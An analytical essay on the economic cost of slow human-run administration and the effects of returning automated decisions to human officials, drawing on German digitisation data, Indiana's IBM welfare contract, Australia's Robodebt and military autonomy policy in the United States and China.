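Germany's Online Access Act of 2017 gave federal, state and local governments until the end of 2022 to put 575 public services online. They met the deadline for 105, according to *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung in Deutschland* (2023), a report by the employer-funded economic institute IW. INSM's *Behörden-Digimeter* (2023) records that a programme to speed up the work had aimed for at least 115 nationwide. By August 2023 the total was 127. Opposition members quoted that figure from the official dashboard in a parliamentary question, which is reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Onlinezugangsgesetz 2.0*. At the pace set between January and August 2023, the other 448 services would have taken until about 2037.

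Money was probably not the main obstacle. The federal part of the programme spent only €268 million of the €443 million available to it in 2021 and 2022, according to the IT-Planungsrat's *OZG-Umsetzung im Programm Bund & Föderal* (2023). Germany's 16 states run much of its administration, and they moved at different speeds. The number of online services ranged from 132 in Saarland to 235 in Bavaria, according to The Local.

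Germany is still behind many other EU countries. The European Commission's *Germany Digital Decade Short Country Report 2026* (2026) lists digital public services among the structural problems that have long held the country back. Denmark came first and Germany 17th in the 2026 edition of an index that the trade association Bitkom compiles from EU data, according to Silicon Saxony's *Bitkom EU Digital Ranking* (2026). For public administration alone, Bitkom ranked Germany 22nd of 27, according to the telephone company peoplefone.

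These ranks make the gap look larger than it is. In the European Commission's *Germany 2024 Digital Decade Country Report*, Germany scored 75.8 out of 100 for citizens' services, against an EU average of 79.4, and 78.6 for business services, against an average of 85.4.

Online services aren't necessarily fast. Saxony-Anhalt had only 139 services online, among the fewest of any German state. Yet a start-up there typically waited 21.5 days in 2021 to enter the commercial register, compared with 35 days nationally and 55 in Saarland. These figures come from *Bürokratiekosten senken* (2025), a report by the Sachverständigenrat, the economists who advise the German government. In Estonia, registration takes at most five working days, or one if the founders choose the fast procedure.

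### How the ifo Institute arrived at €146 billion

The best-known estimate of this cost is in the ifo Institute's *Bureaucracy in Germany Costs 146 Billion Euros a Year* (2024). The institute did the work for the Munich Chamber of Industry and Commerce, which campaigns for less bureaucracy. The full study, *Entgangene Wirtschaftsleistung durch hohen Bürokratieaufwand*, explains the method.

The researchers first built an index of bureaucracy from the World Bank's *Doing Business* surveys. It combines the time and number of steps needed for a building permit, a property registration, tax returns and foreign trade. They then looked for the largest 1 percent of yearly falls in the index, which gave them 27 countries with a major reform. Finally, they compared output per head in those countries with output elsewhere, before and after each reform:

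ln(GDP per head)ᵢₜ = countryᵢ + yearₜ + β · reformᵢₜ + errorᵢₜ

The country term removes lasting differences between countries, and the year term removes worldwide booms and slumps. The reform term is 0 before a country's reform and 1 afterwards, so β is roughly the average gain from reforming. The researchers' preferred estimate of β is 4.6 percent. By that estimate, reforming in 2015 would have gained Germany an average of €1,766 per person per year up to 2022, or €146 billion a year for the whole country.

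β may include the effects of other reforms, because a government that cuts bureaucracy sharply may well change taxes or labour law at about the same time. The reforms themselves are also uncertain, because the researchers inferred them from the index. They attribute the fall in France's index between 2006 and 2007 to a programme under President Sarkozy, but he only took office in May 2007, and the Sachverständigenrat traces France's improvement to faster property registration.

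Falck, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Kosten der Bürokratie in der Schweiz*, used the same method for Switzerland and again found a loss of about 5 percent, although Switzerland has less bureaucracy than the average rich country. The method does not account for this difference, because it gives every country the average gain of the 27 reformers. The researchers call their result a best case and acknowledge that 4.6 percent is at the upper end of international findings. The World Bank stopped the surveys in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for four countries.

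Even if the 4.6 percent is right, only part of it comes from slow officials. Figures that Falck and colleagues published show where Germany lagged:

| Country | Building permit (days) | Property registration (days) | Tax returns (hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 64 | 4 | 132 |
| Estonia | 103 | 18 | 50 |
| Sweden | 117 | 7 | 122 |
| Germany | 126 | 52 | 218 |
| EU average | 180 | 27 | 174 |

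Germany took only nine days longer than Sweden to approve the standard building in these surveys, and was much faster than the EU average. It was much slower at registering property, and its companies spent far longer on tax returns. Much of that tax work takes place inside the company, so having an AI assess the return instead of an official would not change it.

### What digital offices alone might add

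The ifo study also tried to isolate the effect of digital administration. It estimates that Germany's output would be 2.7 percent higher, or €96 billion a year, if the country caught up with Denmark. This estimate is more relevant to a reversal, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from nine EU countries where the share of business services available online jumped between 2014 and 2020. Five of the nine jumps date from 2014, the first year of the data, which leaves almost no earlier period for comparison. One of those five was Germany's, so the estimate of what Germany would gain by catching up is based partly on a jump it had already made.

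The margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 5.1 percent. The study also found that digitisation helped more where bureaucracy was heavier, with the gain rising by 5.2 percentage points for each standard deviation on the index. Taken literally, this means a country with one standard deviation less bureaucracy than average would lose about 2.5 percent of its output by digitising. That is hard to believe, which suggests the model is too fragile to support a precise figure.

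Other estimates for Germany are smaller. The Sachverständigenrat puts the direct cost of federal reporting duties at €65 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of GDP, but the largest items are invoicing and bookkeeping, some of which companies would do anyway. It also cites a model by Pellegrino and Zheng, which estimates that Germany loses 0.17 percent of output to bureaucratic obstacles that make capital more expensive. The same model gives 3.9 percent for France, one of ifo's leading reformers, mainly because so many French firms complain about regulation.

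McKinsey's *Bürokratie rückbauen, Deutschland entlasten* (2026) cites a finding by Diegmann and Kubis that German businesses had to hire 325,000 extra people, about 0.7 percent of the country's workers, over three years to handle bureaucracy. But companies could use AI for their own paperwork even if people still made every official decision.

A reversal would be more worrying if slow administration reduced growth year after year. In the ifo study, the gain from reform rises from 1.6 percent after one year to 8.3 percent after ten. Over that decade, countries that didn't reform grew roughly three quarters of a percentage point a year more slowly than those that did. The study doesn't show whether the gap keeps widening after that, and only countries that reformed by 2012 had ten years of later data.

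The effect seems even larger in Italian provinces. According to the Sachverständigenrat, an OECD study found that raising a provincial administration from the efficiency of Catanzaro in the south to that of Monza in the north would add 2.4 points a year to firms' productivity growth. Over 50 years, a difference of that size would more than triple the productivity of Monza's firms relative to Catanzaro's. Yet income per head in Calabria, the region around Catanzaro, has stayed at roughly half of Lombardy's for decades. If poor administration has held Calabria back, it seems more likely to have kept income at a much lower level than to have slowed growth year after year.

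### Japan's seals and floppy disks

Japan kept its paper procedures even longer than Germany. In 2020, hospitals were still faxing reports of Covid cases to local health offices. That year Taro Kono, the minister for administrative reform, set out to abolish personal seals for nearly all of some 15,000 official procedures. When he tried to remove fax machines from the ministries in 2021, officials raised hundreds of objections and the government backed down. Rules requiring businesses to submit data on floppy disks remained until 2024, when the Digital Agency finished repealing almost all of them.

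Japan's economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s. The collapse in property and share prices at the start of that decade, and the decline in the working-age population that began a few years later, explain this better than the continued use of fax machines. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao found in *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2023) that output per working-age adult grew slightly faster in Japan than in the United States from 1998 to 2019.

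Slow administration probably did not reduce Japan's growth by much, since Japan's workers kept pace with America's for two decades. Japan might have done even better with faster government offices. Foreign companies have invested unusually little there for an economy of its size, and official paperwork may be one reason, alongside language and the close ties between Japanese firms.

### Estonia's 2 percent and Denmark's invoices

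Estonia is the usual example of what a digital state can gain. e-Estonia (2024), the official promoter of the country's digital services, claims in a brochure that digital signatures save at least 2 percent of GDP. Estonia's GDP was €28 billion in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Digital Public Administration Factsheets*, so the saving would have been about €560 million, or €420 per resident.

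If output is proportional to the time people work, 2 percent of GDP is five days of a 250-day working year for every worker. If each digital signature saves half an hour that someone would have spent printing a document and taking it to an office, the average worker, including bus drivers and bakers, would have to sign about 80 documents a year to save five days. That seems high, though not impossible.

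The claim also fits badly with the other figures that appear beside it. The brochure puts the working time saved by exchanging data between offices at more than 2,000 years annually, while e-Estonia's *we have built a digital society* puts it at more than 1,000. Fintech Baltic cites a report by the consulting firm PwC that puts the savings from all of Estonia's digital services at 800 working years and 2 percent of GDP. Estonia had about 670,000 people in work in 2019, so 800 working years is only 0.12 percent of that year's work. Both PwC figures could be right only if nearly all of the saving came from something other than working time.

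The 2 percent figure is best treated as a slogan. It also compares digital signatures with paper, whereas a rival today might email a scanned contract.

Denmark has required citizens and companies to communicate with the authorities digitally since 2014, and the German Council of Economic Experts (Sachverständigenrat) credits this with considerable gains in efficiency. Any single measure can still save little. Nortal, a company that sells such systems, estimates that electronic invoicing saves Danish taxpayers €150 million a year and businesses €50 million. Together, these savings equal about 0.07 percent of Denmark's economy of about €300 billion.

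### A ranking of officials' use of AI

The countries that lag in online services mostly lag in AI too, at least in the ranking by Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026). Public First, a research firm, produced the index for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, with sponsorship from Google, which sells AI to governments. France came last of ten countries, while Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India led, according to The News International's *Which countries are worst and best in public sector AI race?* (2026). Nearly 45 percent of French officials said they never used AI at work. Germany and the United Kingdom also trailed the leaders.

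ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) uses a survey of 3,335 public servants to score officials' enthusiasm, confidence, training, access to tools and everyday use of AI. It doesn't measure whether anyone got a permit sooner. A country scores lower if its officials distrust AI, even if they have good reasons to. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports that over 70 percent of respondents across all ten countries used AI, but only 18 percent thought their government used it effectively.

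France's low place in the survey hasn't obviously hurt it so far. By the accounting firm EY's count, France attracted more foreign investment projects than any other European country in every year from 2019 to 2024, so a country can win investment despite a reputation for heavy bureaucracy. But those years came before the survey and mostly before officials had much AI to use, so they can't show what a lasting gap would do.

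### Whether slow offices drove the laggards' losses

Germany's economy has underperformed its euro-zone peers since 2018, according to Martinez in *Bureaucracy costs Germany up to 146 billion euros per year, Ifo says*. Demmelhuber, Dörr and colleagues note in *Firmenbefragung zum Thema Bürokratie in Deutschland* that the country fell from 6th to 24th in the IMD business school's competitiveness ranking in a decade. In their survey, 63 percent of firms said that bureaucracy reduced their investment.

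But slow administration doesn't explain the timing of Germany's decline very well. On ifo's own index, German bureaucracy hardly changed in 15 years, so it was about as slow when Germany ranked 6th. Other countries' administrations did improve, and the cost of complying with German federal law has risen since 2021, which could explain a gradual decline. The sharper shocks had other causes. Germany lost its cheap Russian gas in 2022, its largest generation of workers is retiring, and Chinese carmakers now compete with its biggest export industry.

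Tax also affects investment. German companies pay about 30 percent on their profits and Danish ones 22 percent. On De Mooij and Ederveen's median estimate, cutting the German rate to the Danish level would raise foreign investment in Germany by roughly a quarter. Faster administration seems to have a smaller effect on the number of companies. The Sachverständigenrat cites research by Tomasi and others on 22 European economies, in which cutting the length of administrative procedures from Italy's level to Norway's would increase market entries by 6.4 percent and exits by 5.4 percent.

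A fast digital state does not guarantee prosperity either. Estonia's output per head, adjusted for prices, was 16 percent below the EU average in 2019, while Germany's was about a fifth above it. Estonia's productivity growth has slowed since the financial crisis, according to the OECD. Denmark has done better recently, but much of its growth came from the drug company Novo Nordisk.

Slow administration has probably made Germany poorer, perhaps by 1 or 2 percent of output, though that range is a guess based on estimates from 0.17 to 4.6 percent. The loss hasn't forced Germany to catch up with Denmark's administration, even though business groups have demanded faster government offices for years and governments of both main parties have promised them.

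### Whether AI could open a wider gap

Someone who expects competition to make a reversal fail can reply that web forms are a poor guide to the effects of AI. A web form changes how an application arrives, but an official still has to decide it. An AI agent could also make the decision, so Germany might lag much further behind an automated state than it does behind Denmark.

A registration that takes an official 52 days might take an AI agent five minutes, but the applicant can't gain more than those 52 days. If an investor needs a return of 8 percent a year and the wait holds up her whole project, it costs her about 1.1 percent of the project's value. Sweden's seven-day wait would cost her 0.15 percent. Matching Sweden would therefore bring almost nine tenths of the benefit of instant registration, and Sweden reached seven days without AI agents.

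The reply is more convincing if AI also speeds up the rest of a project. Suppose a company spends a year planning a factory and then waits 52 days for an official, so that the wait is an eighth of the total time. If AI cuts the planning to a month, the same wait becomes nearly two thirds of the total, and an investor would have much more reason to choose a country without it.

The Sachverständigenrat suggests shortening such waits by treating a permit as granted if the authority misses its deadline. This would weaken a requirement that humans make the decisions, since an overworked office would approve some projects that nobody had examined. To keep people in charge without that compromise, a country would need human offices about as fast as Sweden's.

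## What happened where human casework was restored

The US state of Indiana automated much of its welfare system from 2007, then returned eligibility decisions to officials in local offices just over two years later. Australia hired thousands of benefits staff after its automated debt scheme, Robodebt, collapsed. Germany's experience doesn't show what happens when a government goes back to human officials, because Germany never automated its decisions.

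Both systems were much simpler than today's AI. Indiana's consisted of web forms, call centres, scanned documents and software that assigned tasks. Robodebt mostly did arithmetic, spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights to work out whether they had been overpaid. Both also served people badly, so restoring human casework could improve the service. A country whose AI decided claims quickly and accurately would lose more by doing so.

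### Indiana's contract with IBM

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise what Governor Mitch Daniels called "America's worst welfare system". About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres. Each caseworker had previously looked after a set of families. Under the new system, software put tasks in a queue, and an applicant who phoned twice spoke to two different people. State officials still made the final decisions on eligibility, so a rule requiring humans to make those decisions would probably not have prevented these changes.

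IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state then halted the rollout, leaving 33 of its 92 counties under the old system. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used this incomplete rollout to measure the effect of automation. They compared the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change elsewhere in Indiana over the same months, excluding the two most populous counties. For example, if enrolment had grown by 10 percent in the other counties and fallen by 6.5 percent in the automated ones, they would estimate that automation had reduced enrolment by 15 percent.

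This comparison is much cleaner than ifo's comparison of whole countries. Food-assistance enrolment in the two groups of counties had moved almost in parallel for 18 years. The recession affected unemployment similarly in both groups. Leaving out the counties with severe floods in 2008 changed the results little.

A year after automation, 15 percent fewer people received food assistance through SNAP than would have without it. The drop was 24 percent for TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children, and 4 percent for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The differences seem to come mainly from how often people had to prove they still qualified, which was every six months for TANF but typically once a year for Medicaid. Even among people who received all three benefits, far more lost TANF than lost Medicaid.

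Spending on SNAP benefits in the automated counties was 8.8 percent lower over the first three years. Some of the people kept out were probably not entitled to help, since overpayments also fell. But the people who dropped out of SNAP in these counties were poorer, on average, than those who dropped out elsewhere. A finance ministry could mistake the lower spending for a saving, and a rival government that cut its benefits bill this way would look cheaper without having become more efficient.

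SNAP enrolment began to recover when Indiana and IBM revised their arrangements, which was before local offices took over again. The recovery slowed after the contract ended, so the return of caseworkers can't explain all of it. Four years after the state shut down the automated system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower in the counties that had used it. SNAP enrolment was 3 percent lower, though that difference could be due to chance, and the gap in TANF enrolment had closed.

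### What going back cost Indiana

Daniels dismissed IBM in October 2009 because the promised service improvements had not arrived, eWeek reported. He still expected the project to save hundreds of millions of dollars, and he reversed only part of it. The state's "hybrid" system moved workers from call centres to county offices, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana releases details of new welfare system*. It also kept most of IBM's subcontractors. Anne Murphy, who ran the welfare agency, had earlier ruled out giving every recipient a single caseworker again, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch*.

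Accuracy improved around the time of the change. Indiana's SNAP payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, fell from 7.13 percent in the 2009 fiscal year to 2.60 percent in 2010, according to the federal government's *FY 2010 SNAP High Performance Bonuses* (2011). The national average fell from 4.36 percent to 3.81 percent over the same period. Federal officials, who had fined Indiana for its errors a year earlier, paid it a bonus of $1.6 million. State officials credited the hybrid system, according to WFPL's *Indiana rewarded for reducing food stamp errors*.

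They may have claimed too much, because Texas and Illinois cut their error rates by almost the same amount that year. The hybrid system also did not start until January 2010, a quarter of the way through the federal fiscal year, and the figures include the counties that IBM's system never reached. But errors should have risen if returning decisions to local offices had caused much confusion.

Payment error rates also leave out people who are wrongly denied benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *Indiana’s bumpy road to privatization* (2011) reported that Indiana had done better than the national average on wrongful denials from 2001 to 2007. IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract* reported that the share of mishandled claims rose from 4.38 percent before the contract to 18.2 percent during it. The evidence on speed after the reversal is much weaker. Daniels said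 in a statement quoted by Law360 (2012) that Indiana now had its most timely and cost-effective system ever, but the state was suing IBM at the time.

That lawsuit gives the best figures for cost. A court put Indiana's damages at $128 million. Of that, $125 million was direct damages, which the Indiana Court of Appeals described as based largely on the cost of the hybrid system. Indiana owed IBM $49.5 million, so IBM had to pay about $78 million (Indiana Office of Court Services, *IBM v. State*, 2019).

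The true cost could have been higher than $125 million, because the contract capped direct damages at that amount and the trial court refused to count the salaries of new state employees. It could also have been lower, because some of the money went to fixing a system that needed fixing anyway. Even $250 million would have been less than 0.1 percent of Indiana's annual output, then roughly $280 billion.

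### Pressure from Washington

No neighbouring state seems to have gained from Indiana's troubles. To check their method, Wu and Meyer added border counties in nearby states and got very similar results, which suggests that SNAP enrolment in those counties moved much as it did in Indiana's other counties. If many claimants had crossed the border to escape the call centres, enrolment there should have risen faster. But benefits administration is among the government functions least exposed to competition, so Indiana's experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a country that restored human decisions in customs or factory permits.

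The outside pressure on Indiana came from the federal government, which at first pushed against automation. In 2008 the Department of Agriculture recommended delaying any further rollout because claimants were waiting too long, according to Government Technology.

New federal penalties now push states to cut SNAP errors, and some have turned to AI. Indiana's error rate was 9.77 percent in 2025, slightly below the national average of 10.62 percent, according to ABC57's *Indiana FSSA breaks down report on SNAP error rates*. Klemann (2026) reported in *Thousands of Hoosiers removed from food assistance* that the penalties will cost Indiana at least $64 million unless it gets its rate below 6 percent. Since 1 October 2026 states have also had to pay 75 percent of SNAP's administrative costs, up from 50 percent, so cutting those costs saves them more.

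So far Indiana has responded mainly by hiring people. It created 65 posts to reduce errors, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana SNAP payment error rate rises* (2026). At an assumed $80,000 each, the posts would cost $5.2 million a year, about a twelfth of the smallest penalty. Sunshine Beam, the official in charge, says errors have fallen since the hiring began, but her forecasts deserve some caution because in April she expected the 2025 rate to be between 6 and 7 percent. The state is also testing AI to detect Medicaid fraud, according to Indiana FSSA's *State of Indiana Partners with CMS and Oracle* (2026).

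Michigan has gone further, despite its own history of failed automation. Its welfare department uses an AI tool to help staff review SNAP cases line by line before any money goes out, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Two years earlier, another Michigan agency had settled for $20 million after wrongly accusing 3,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

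An analyst told Axios that the federal law had helped push state governments into the AI era (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). But that pressure comes from a fixed 6 percent threshold, not from competition between states, so Michigan would face the same bill even if every other state went back to paper.

### Australia's extra staff after Robodebt

Australia's government abandoned Robodebt because it was unlawful, but Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, remained short of staff. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, blamed his predecessors for removing more than 3,800 frontline workers, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *3,000 Staffing Boost for Services Australia*. Shorten's *500,000 claims slashed from Services Australia backlog* puts the number of staff cut at about 6,000. The Canberra Times reported that people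 who rang the benefits line in late 2023 waited 33 minutes on average, and that over six months the agency played more than 7.4 million messages telling callers the lines were full.

The government then recruited 3,000 people for A$228 million, or A$76,000 each. Outstanding claims fell from 1.35 million in early February 2024 to about 460,000 on 21 July, according to Government News' *Services Australia says outstanding claims reduced by 66 per cent*. The average time to process a claim for JobSeeker, the main unemployment benefit, fell from 22 days to 6, and the wait for parents enrolling a newborn fell from 25 days to 4.

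These comparisons somewhat overstate what the new staff achieved. The shorter times cover only the first three weeks of a financial year, while the longer ones are averages for the whole previous year. February may also be a busy month, because students claim benefits around the start of the Australian academic year. Waits had lengthened under Shorten's own government too. The NSW Liberal Party's *Services Australia staff splurge an admission of failure by Bill Shorten* cites a childcare payment for which the wait rose from 39 days in 2021–22 to 98 by August 2023, and blames cuts to technology staff. Still, the agency could hardly have cleared 890,000 claims from its backlog in under six months without more staff.

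This was only loosely a reversal, because the recruits mostly handled new claims and phone calls, while Robodebt had pursued old overpayments. It is better evidence of how fast an agency can rebuild its human staff and whether it can afford to keep them. Services Australia received A$1.8 billion over three years, part of which paid for 4,030 additional staff in the first full year and 3,530 in the next (Services Australia, 2024). Services Australia's *Budget 2026-27* (2026) provides another A$1.7 billion over two years, with about 3,000 of them kept on.

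So the surge has become a recurring expense. The A$892 million for 2026–27 also covers emergency response and other operations, but the whole sum is only about 0.03 percent of Australia's nearly A$3 trillion economy. No other country gains when an Australian waits longer for unemployment benefit. Services Australia has since adopted a strategy for using more automation and AI, more likely because of its own costs and queues than because of anything a foreign government has done.

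After a scandal over childcare benefits, the Dutch tax authority stopped using a risk model that had picked out claims for officials to check. The government has promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. These payments should count as a cost of the failed system rather than of returning decisions to people, because the government would owe them even if new software had taken over the next day.

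### Obstacles at home that look like competition

Before Indiana ended its outsourcing contract, Severns, a lawyer for about 150 people on Medicaid and food stamps, told the Indianapolis Business Journal that it was "unthinkable to pull the plug because those guys run the system now". Caseworkers had begun leaving in 2005 because they expected the governor to outsource their work, and the state had transferred the remaining 1,500 to a contractor.

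Indiana ended the contract anyway, but could do so only by keeping most of the suppliers. It owed IBM $40 million for taking over the subcontracts and $9.5 million for computers it kept. Officials then expected to need about two months to fix the bugs, the Indianapolis Business Journal reported. Indiana would have faced the same constraints if no other state had automated anything, though a minister could still blame them on competition.

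Rehiring takes time even when it is funded. Indiana had filled 31 of its 65 new SNAP posts by March 2026. It also wanted 400 people to check Medicaid eligibility, and about 50 had started about a month after recruitment began, according to Indiana Public Media's *FSSA hiring 400 employees to monitor Medicaid eligibility ahead of work requirements* (2026). Australia announced its 3,000 posts in late 2023 and still had 1.35 million claims waiting the following February. The Australian Department of Social Services' release *3,000 extra staff to help Services Australia* says the number fell within weeks of the recruits starting work.

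A staff shortage of a few months can cause delays that last for years. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month but can decide only 8,000 while it recruits. After six months it has a backlog of 12,000. If it then has enough staff to decide 10,500 a month, it needs another two years to clear the backlog. Voters would wait longer than they had under AI for most of a parliamentary term, and might conclude that human officials can't do the job.

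Governments can also write rules that only software can practically apply. Federal work requirements for some Medicaid recipients take effect on 1 January 2027, and Indiana will have to check compliance at least quarterly among members of its plan, which covers 560,000 people. If each check takes ten minutes and an official works 1,600 hours a year, checking everyone once a year takes about 60 officials, and checking quarterly takes more than 230. If software had made weekly checks normal, replacing it would take about 3,000 officials for this one rule. The government would then have to simplify the rule before returning the work to officials.

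IBM's system required electronic records, so people had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper, and some lost their benefits because they couldn't find the documents in time. Returning casework to officials could cause similar trouble if the agency had kept its records in a form that only the software could use. A government that thinks voters may one day want officials back can prepare cheaply by requiring records that a caseworker can read, and by agreeing in the original contract what it would pay to take over the suppliers.

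## Defence, intelligence and cyber security

In war, an opponent gains directly from the other side's delay and may exploit it within seconds, whereas no neighbouring state gained when Indiana's welfare offices fell behind. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons, and AI in command and control, increasingly essential to military strength. If they are right, requiring humans to make decisions would probably do a country the most harm in its armed forces. The country might also have to automate its tax and benefits offices to keep up, but the military need alone does not show that.

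### How a delay can lose an engagement

A defender has to detect an attack, decide what to do and act before the attack succeeds. A faster attacker leaves less time for all three. Machines already do most of the detecting, so the human decision takes up a growing share of the time that remains. A rival that automates its own decisions may also strike again before the defender has answered the first attack.

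Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second. It will hit in 100 seconds. If the ship needs 20 seconds to identify it and must launch an interceptor at least 40 seconds before impact, the crew has 40 seconds to decide. An officer who needs 15 seconds for each missile can approve two launches, so if ten missiles arrive together, eight get through. If a rival builds missiles that fly at 400 metres a second, the officer has time to approve only one launch.

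The numbers are invented, but American policy already allows for this problem. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed, and three to approve it before it enters service. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, if those systems fire only at objects such as missiles.

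Delay matters more for an interceptor than for a permit, because a late interceptor is useless while a late permit still has some value. But a defender who is already fast enough gains little from more speed. Commanders often have hours to decide whether to attack a bridge, for example, so requiring a person to make that decision may not put them at a disadvantage.

### Approval, veto and full autonomy

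The degrees of human control over weapons resemble those in civil administration. Military writers often use "human in the loop" when a person must approve each action, and "human on the loop" when the system acts on its own but a person supervises it and can intervene.

| Degree of control | Pentagon's term | What the operator does | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | The weapon can attack only what the operator has already selected |
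| Supervision with a veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an attack | The veto is lost |
| Full autonomy | Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects its own targets | The weapon carries on |

A veto saves time because the system acts unless someone stops it, but it may give the supervisor very little control. The supervisor on the ship would have four seconds to consider each of the ten missiles. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

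People can also decide in advance when a system may fire without further approval. A captain might switch on automatic defence for an hour, in an area without airliners, and accept responsibility for what it shoots down. This keeps some human judgment without requiring approval for each missile. Similarly, Abu Dhabi's officials are responsible for the rules that its software applies to routine permits.

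A commander's approval may not clearly cover the targets that autonomous weapons attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones hunt for them individually, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

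A weapon's autonomy also depends on what its users allow. The American arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. Armed forces could return such decisions to people without scrapping the weapon, although crews would need training and reliable radio links.

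### What drones in Ukraine add to the argument

Drones have caused an estimated 70 percent or so of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The figure shows how effective cheap drones have become, but it doesn't measure the value of autonomy, because human pilots have steered many of them.

The stronger argument for autonomous drones in Ukraine is that operators lose contact with them. When the enemy jams the radio signal, a drone that needs approval for its final attack becomes useless, however quickly its operator decides. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones could then adjust their course and strike even after losing the signal.

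Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a drone it deployed in February 2025, which Ukrainian intelligence says can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. If so, a rival has already fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. The deployment doesn't show how often the V2U hits the right target, or how much worse it would do if a person chose the target before the signal failed.

### Cyber defence and intelligence

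Cyber attackers can try thousands of systems at once, and as of 2026 AI can carry out many of the steps of an intrusion. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert can check 42 in a seven-hour shift. If attackers use AI to raise an office's alerts from 40 a day to 4,000, the office needs about 95 analysts instead of one, including some on night shifts.

Software can disconnect a suspicious computer within seconds, and mistakes usually do little harm. For example, an employee may lose access for an hour until a technician restores it. Full autonomy is therefore much easier to defend in cyber security than in weapons, at least for actions that people can undo. It is harder to defend for actions such as shutting down a hospital's network or attacking a foreign server. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover cyber capabilities.

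Intelligence agencies also have too much material to process, but their analysts usually have longer to decide what it means. AI can search a million intercepted messages while a person still draws the conclusions. If rivals use AI to produce more messages and more deception, an agency without it could miss important evidence. David Omand, who once ran Britain's signals intelligence agency, has warned of the opposite danger, that agencies will get better at counting what people do than at explaining why they do it.

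### What the United States and China require

Current American policy doesn't require a human to approve every attack. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel working on defence against drones who said in 2021 that policy required a person in the decision cycle, and explains that he was wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase about human judgment ambiguous when it revised the directive. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

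China's published position on autonomous weapons sounds strict but would prohibit very little, because few commanders would want the weapons it covers. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China listed five features of the weapons it wanted to restrict, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they would learn by themselves in ways that exceeded human expectations. In a 2022 paper, it treated autonomous weapons as acceptable if they stayed under human control. Neither paper shows how much control Chinese officers keep in practice.

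The American government repeatedly cited its rivals in 2026 as it removed limits on military AI. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy that called military AI a race. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, writing that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but the Pentagon expects systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors.

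President Trump made the same case in June in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum offers no evidence for this claim. It gave the Pentagon until early September to update Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

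In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz write that the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI. Many saw this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had insisted that humans make the final decision to use force.

These documents show that a government will cite foreign competition when it loosens limits on military AI, but not that competition left it no choice. The Pentagon told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and its doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September is still a proposal. National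 Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that his staff have until October 2027 to work out how to establish it. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports earlier internal deadlines.

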